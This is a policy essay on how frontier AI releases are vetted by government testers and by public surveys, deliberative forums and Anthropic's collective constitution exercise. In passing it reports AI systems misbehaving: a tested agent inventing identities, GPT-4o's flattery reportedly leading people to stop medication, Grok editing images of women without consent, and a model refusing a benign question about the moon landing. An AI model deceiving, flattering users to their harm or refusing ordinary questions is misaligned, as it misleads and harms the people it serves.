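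These findings are of little use in estimating how much testing before release delays deployment. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten of the 96 months studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The comparison with the United States would also miss a delay that affected every country equally, such as an American review that held up a worldwide launch. Companies have an interest in publicly blaming regulators for delays, so the 82% is more likely to be too high than too low.

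A GovAI study suggests that American national security policy may now restrict European access more than Europe's own rules do, given the limits on trusted-access models and the June directive that took Fable 5 offline worldwide until the Commerce Department lifted it. Europeans had no vote in choosing the officials who made those decisions.

### Delay, capacity and favouritism

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days apart, so a full 30-day review could fill more than a third of the time between releases. But a developer can run the review alongside its own final tests, and losing a model after launch disrupts customers more than waiting for it. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, with no warning. Government testers had examined it before launch, so a review does not guarantee against such an outage. It does give the developer a chance to change the safeguards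 before anyone relies on the model, which matters most for models with published weights.

Capacity is the harder problem. The 375 releases in GovAI's count average about 47 a year from just four companies. Giving each a 30-day review would mean about four reviews under way at a time, and CAISI's whole budget would come to roughly $210,000 per release. Most of these releases are minor variants that need no full review, but someone has to identify the ones that do, and developers have a strong incentive to call their models minor. An agency with few resources ends up relying on the developer's own tests, so the company is largely checking itself under a government's name. The British institute's larger budget lets it design its own tests, which is how it found the agent with the invented identities.

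The fear of capture, that a regulator will come to serve the industry it supervises, has some basis on both sides of the Atlantic. Technology executives reportedly helped to shrink the June order. In Britain, officials vetting Rishi Sunak's move to an advisory post at Anthropic warned of a risk of unfair access. They noted that his government had launched AI initiatives that could be seen to benefit such a company (UK government, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*). The chair of a parliamentary committee has also raised possible conflicts of interest between another public post and a senior role at Anthropic (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

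Banning everyone who has worked in the industry would not solve this, because few other people know how to test a frontier model. CAISI's troubles began when officials removed a director over industry ties. Dependence on the companies for access to their models is a subtler form of capture. The British institute reported that Mythos 5 had misbehaved, and within weeks the next Mythos went untested. No public evidence connects the two events, but a tester that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. A legal right to access would remove that reason.

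Finally, a government can use clearance to reward friends. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute, described the administration's approach as volatile and as undercutting safety and governance worldwide. When the criteria are secret, a company that is treated harshly cannot tell whether its model or its politics is the reason. Defenders of a close link to the White House can fairly answer that somebody has to settle disputes between agencies quickly, but an official with the final word could still publish the reasons. Officials who gave two models the same score and treated them differently would then have to explain why.

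### Whom a regulator speaks for

A developer could argue that it need not consult the public about a model it has cleared with the government, since elected leaders already speak for the public. This argument has some merit. Unlike a focus group, government officials have access to classified information about threats, can protect people who will never hear of the model, and answer to politicians whom voters can remove.

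But officials have their own interests in the models they review. The NSA was using Mythos Preview in April, and the White House objected to sharing it more widely partly because it feared this would slow the government's own use. The June order aims to promote American AI as well as secure it, and Britain wants its institute to give the country a leading role in setting world standards. Regulators also answer to their own countries. The American officials who suspended Fable 5 did not have to consider the British hospitals that were trying it, and the White House held models back from British testers to protect American systems first.

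Government testing leaves out much of what people complain about. None of the American reviews would have covered whether GPT-4o flattered people into stopping their medication, or whether the women in Grok's pictures had agreed to appear in them. The EU's code comes closer because it covers harmful manipulation, but it focuses on very large harms. The public also does not seem to see its government as a reliable representative of its interests. In CBS News' polling, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not make sure that people use AI appropriately.

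Accountability to elected representatives is weaker than it looks, even where the testers do good work. A British minister told Parliament that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models the institute tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a committee of MPs, complained that it had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting. In the United States, *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues that industry self-regulation can work but that public trust requires involving other major stakeholders as well as the government. This makes the government one of the parties to consult, which seems the right role for it.

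As with Fable 5, the Vroom–Yetton rules require a company to consult a government that can stop a release, but handing over a model for testing only gathers facts. A company that has satisfied the NSA still has to answer the seven questions for users, rights holders and the people the model may harm.

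## Surveys and assemblies: asking the general public

When a government tests a model, it represents the public only loosely. Several developers have asked members of the public directly, and their main exercises since 2023 differ widely in whom they reached and what participants did.

| Exercise | When | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic) | 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Proposed rules and voted on them |
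| Community forum on generative AI (Meta) | October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Deliberated |
| Community forum on AI agents (Meta) | October 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Deliberated |
| Public input on the Model Spec (OpenAI) | 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked sample answers |
| Industry-Wide Forum (six companies) | November 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | Deliberated |
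| Anthropic Public Record | November to December 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Answered a survey |
| Anthropic's user interviews | December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Talked to a chatbot |

### What people think and what they would think

A survey records the opinions people already hold, whereas participants in a deliberative assembly learn about the issue and discuss it before giving their opinions. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs deliberative polls in which participants answer the same questions before and after deliberating, so the organisers can see how much opinions changed.

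A company that wants to know whether a change will anger its users next week needs a survey, because those users will not have read a briefing. An assembly is better for learning what people would accept once they understood the drawbacks. For example, an assembly that had heard about the age software's errors might have judged erotica for adults differently from the people OpenAI surveyed.

An assembly's weak point is its briefing, because whoever writes it can steer the result. Outside experts can check the briefing for balance. A control group, which answers the questions without deliberating, shows whether opinions would have changed anyway. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 exercise with control groups, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms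 that make decisions about consumers. No developer's release depended on the exercise.

### Ninety-five ideas for Claude

Anthropic trains Claude partly by having it follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to have the public write an alternative. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

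For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited a sample that matched American adults by age, gender, income and region, and screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it. Participants voted on short statements on the website Polis, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything a constitution could not achieve.

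To choose among these, they used a score that protects minorities from being outvoted. Software sorted the participants into groups that voted alike, which in this case produced two, and multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

Group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained. That put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. A statement with 95% support in a large group and 60% in a small one would score 0.57 and be excluded, even though most participants supported it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the exercise as a step towards more democratic training but objects that it is still a form of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority large and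 distinct enough to form its own group, but a minority of one in 20, spread across both groups, could be outvoted on every statement.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model did as well on language and maths and showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so chance may account for some of these differences. They also had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its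 constitution.

Anthropic later added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The change was real but small, given the 95 ideas. In January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with a document that mostly explains its reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* argues that publishing the document lets people give useful feedback. That feedback comes after the company has written the rules.

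In 2023, the researchers removed suggestions such as "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not put them into effect. That was sensible for training a model, but it also removed some of the public's views on what the system should be connected to, which is a deployment question. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although release decisions consist largely of weighing such conflicts.

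### Meta's forums

Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran a pilot forum on climate misinformation in 2022 and has since run forums with Stanford on bullying in virtual worlds and on AI. Polling firms recruit a representative sample in each country, and the organisers supply internet access and childcare to people who need them. Participants study briefing materials, talk in groups of eight to ten on a platform where software moderates the discussion, question a panel of experts, and fill in a final survey.

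*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), Meta's own account of the 2023 forum on generative AI, reports that opinions shifted by as much as 20.5% on some questions. Majorities accepted chatbots that seem human and chatbots that draw on past conversations, provided that people know about it. In every country, most participants thought AI had had a positive effect, and more thought so after deliberating. Perhaps people fear AI less when they understand it better, but Meta sells AI and helped organise the forum, so it has an interest in that result.

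Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with guiding notifications about AI activity, the company's approach to what chatbots remember, and a decision to give AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip) a neutral manner by default. The most specific change Meta reports is a tool that automatically detects speech in public spaces, which it attributes to its forum on virtual worlds. Most of these findings let Meta do something it probably wanted to do, as long as it told people. Meta lists no case in which a forum stopped a plan, which would be much stronger evidence of influence.

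In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum on AI agents. The list of companies did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefings. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that public participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing them.

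Participants had in effect said that an agent should not be released if it could complete a payment without approval. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* repeats the finding but mentions no product that the company changed or held back because of it. Companies were already selling agents by then. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* notes that "deployment is happening right now, and decisions are de facto being made".

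### Rankings and interviews

OpenAI's exercise was about the rules in its Model Spec, but participants did not read the document. They each saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that it agreed with people about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had trained the ranking model partly on human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the text of the Spec.

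Staff and a model each turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some for the next version, deferred others, and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. It deserves credit for disclosing these decisions and publishing the data. But it never showed the proposals to the participants to check that it had understood them, and it acknowledged that a largely automated process might not give its rules enough legitimacy. It was also less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important ones.

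Anthropic's interviews reached far more people. For one week the company invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude that asked set questions and followed up on the answers. Other Claude-based software then sorted the replies. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted from it. The most common worry was unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%). About 15% raised gaps in how AI is governed.

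Anthropic's interviews with 80,000 volunteers are no more representative than 800 interviews would be if the same kinds of people volunteered. The volunteers already used Claude, and Claude interviewed them, asking about their hopes first. Two-thirds of them viewed AI positively. In a poll of American adults six months later, only 18% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The questions and the countries differed, but a gap this large suggests that a company misses a lot when it asks only its customers. Anthropic says that the interviews inform how it builds Claude and led it to plan a study of Claude's effects on well-being, but it mentions no change to a release.

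### The Anthropic Public Record and other polls

Anthropic also paid for a survey that included people who never use AI. YouGov, a polling company, questioned members of its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic (2026) published the results on 12 June.

| Who should decide how AI is developed and used | Share of Americans who trust them |
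|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The survey also found that 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Most Americans who distrust both companies and officials still want officials to restrain the companies. When people chose the three measures most likely to make AI serve humanity, 47% included legal liability for harm and 29% included independent watchdogs with real power.

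The sample is so large that chance alone would move the national figures by only about 0.6 points, but that margin doesn't account for differences between people who join online panels and people who don't. Anthropic commissioned the survey, chose the questions, and published the results on the same day that the government made it switch off Claude Fable 5. Evidence of public demand for regulation suits the company, which has policies to promote, including a proposal to let the government block or recall dangerous AI. But it gains little from finding that its industry is the least trusted institution on the list, so that result is easier to believe.

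Independent polling supports the broad picture. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, used a panel the centre had recruited at random. In February and March 2026, 65% of 1,330 respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, 68% of 1,320 said so, a rise within the margin of error. Only 8% said "too much" in each round, even though the second began while Fable 5 was offline by government order. That intervention doesn't seem to have reduced demand for more regulation, although about a quarter of respondents had heard little or nothing about AI and many may have missed the news.

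Annenberg's polling also suggests less bipartisan consensus than Anthropic describes. In Anthropic's survey, 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted government involvement, a gap of 11 points. In Annenberg's second poll, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, a gap of 22 points. Wanting government involvement also doesn't necessarily mean wanting much of it. Of the eight specific areas Anthropic asked about, only privacy and child safety had majorities for more than a minimal role.

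Small differences in wording can reverse poll results about company self-regulation. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of how three governments consulted citizens about AI, cites a 2024 poll in which people preferred that AI developers do the regulating. When the same pollsters asked whether people trusted technology companies to regulate themselves, 21% said yes.

### No vote on a release

As far as the public record shows, none of these exercises asked people whether a company should release a particular model, when, or to whom. In 2023 Anthropic asked people what rules a chatbot should follow, and in 2025 it asked about their hopes and fears for AI. OpenAI showed people sample answers. Meta's criteria for choosing a topic all but rule out questions about a particular release, because an issue must affect a whole category of governance, "not just a single product".

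OpenAI's exercise came closest because it touched on erotica, which the company had not yet allowed, but participants judged individual answers and were not asked about a launch. The closest thing to a public consultation on release was run by a government. *Lost in Translation* examines a request for public comment by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration on models with openly available weights, which concerned a whole class of releases, not any one company's decision. The study also covers consultations in Colombia and Australia, and its subtitle gives its verdict on all three, that policymakers "are not really listening".

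In terms of the five decision processes, the surveys gathered facts, Anthropic's 2023 exercise came close to consulting people individually, and the forums consulted them as a group. All of these efforts concerned how models behave, and the companies made release decisions without the public.

There are some good reasons to consult the public about a model's behaviour rather than its release. A company can revise a rule of behaviour quickly, and the public can discuss it without learning anything useful to attackers or rivals. People also encounter a model's behaviour every day, while few notice its release date. But rules of behaviour cannot settle whether a model should be available at all. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) criticises research on "democratic" AI for concentrating on development and neglecting what happens after deployment. Citizens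 in a democracy can withdraw their consent as well as give instructions, and the paper proposes collecting individuals' reports of their experience with a system in use. Users of GPT-4o did this informally in April 2025 when they posted its flattering answers online, and OpenAI rolled back the update within days.

### Participation as decoration

A serious criticism is that these exercises make companies look accountable without giving anybody power. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. In participation as work, people's clicks and photographs improve a system, often without their knowledge or pay. In consultation, a company invites people to a short project and then moves on. Justice would require a long partnership that benefits both sides. The researchers warn that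 workshops become performances when a city requires them for a building permit and the experts ignore what people say.

*Power to the People?* (2022) describes a precedent from the 1970s and 1980s, when American companies brought office workers into the design of office technology. This improved the products but was very unlikely to empower the workers. The paper also argues that people can participate only if they know they are doing so. By that standard, the users whose thumbs-up ratings helped launch the flattering version of GPT-4o did not participate.

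A company can benefit from consulting the public even if the consultation changes nothing. In the NASA experiment, people supported a decision more when they heard that the public had taken part.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) makes a different argument, which would hold even if every company were sincere. It compares exercises by their goal, who takes part, the form participation takes and what is at stake. Anthropic's 2023 exercise does fairly well on the first two, but the stakes are low because participants cannot tell how their votes will affect the model and have little say over whether the company develops it. The paper argues that there is a "participatory ceiling": a model meant for nearly every purpose affects so many people in so many ways that no community can meaningfully shape it. It recommends moving participation to a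 narrower level, such as clinical care, finance or journalism, where patients or reporters can set shared rules for the uses that affect them.

Defenders can point to changes that participation produced, such as the disability principle and Meta's speech tool. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) write in *Which Humans?* that participatory methods help developers anticipate harm early and make technology more acceptable, though they concede that trying to serve everyone may conflict with designs centred on a community. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* argues that people in the forums were open to many uses of AI as long as companies informed them properly. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, sets out the underlying principle that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss it and understand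 the reasons for it. Even an exercise with no power over a company's decisions serves that principle a little if the company explains them.

The defence works for rules of behaviour but does little to answer the objection about power, since a company that adopts only the advice it likes has given up no power. The ceiling may be lower for models than for features, though. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model will do, but people can discuss whether a chatbot should write erotica or whether an image tool should undress strangers in photographs. Many of the decisions that went badly in 2025 and 2026 were about specific features like these.

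### What a panel on a release would need

Time is the most obvious obstacle. OpenAI acknowledged that improving on its own exercise would take more time for deliberation, even though that exercise had no launch date to meet. Huang and colleagues recommend allowing more time in communities that have had little contact with generative AI. With less than three months between Fable 5 and its successor, recruiting and briefing a new sample for every model would take up much of the interval. A standing panel of, say, 100 people could avoid this by serving for a year and learning the basics before any release was due. They could then discuss a model during the weeks when government testers already have it. Members would gradually become less like the general public, so the company would need to replace some of them regularly.

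A random sample would also miss many of the people most at risk. In a panel of 100, a group that makes up 2% of the population would have two members on average. A panel on a release that mainly threatens one group, as Grok's image editing threatened women whose photographs were online, would need extra seats for people from that group or for organisations that support them.

Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to public panels than it looks. Sloane and colleagues acknowledge that companies find it hard to share knowledge about proprietary products, and a company should not show an unfixed software flaw to a hundred members of the public. But a panel could have discussed the withdrawal of GPT-4o, Sora's opt-out rule for characters or the age limit for adult mode using figures that the company could safely disclose in confidence. Cybersecurity releases such as Mythos Preview are harder. Experts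 with access to the evidence could estimate how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, and the panel could then judge whether the benefits justify that risk and who should get protection first. The panel would have to trust the experts, and given the survey results, it would probably trust them more if the company had not picked them.

The panel's mandate matters most. Unlike the advisers on adult mode, the panel should hear the question before the company announces a release date. The company should say at the start what is not negotiable, as John Clayton Thomas recommends to public managers, so that members don't spend time on options the law forbids. It also has to say what it will do with the answer. Promising to accept whatever the panel decides would make this a joint decision, which the Vroom–Yetton rules exclude when the public does not share the company's goals. A duty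 to reply in writing before the release fits those rules and still puts some pressure on the company.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI laboratories publish a register of their decisions for every release. The paper argues that a laboratory can do this without permission, and that competitors would learn how it governs itself but not what its models can do. If the register included the panel's advice and the company's reply, anyone could count how often the advice had changed a release. A panel that had not delayed or altered any of a dozen releases would seem to have no real influence, unless its members had agreed with the company every time.
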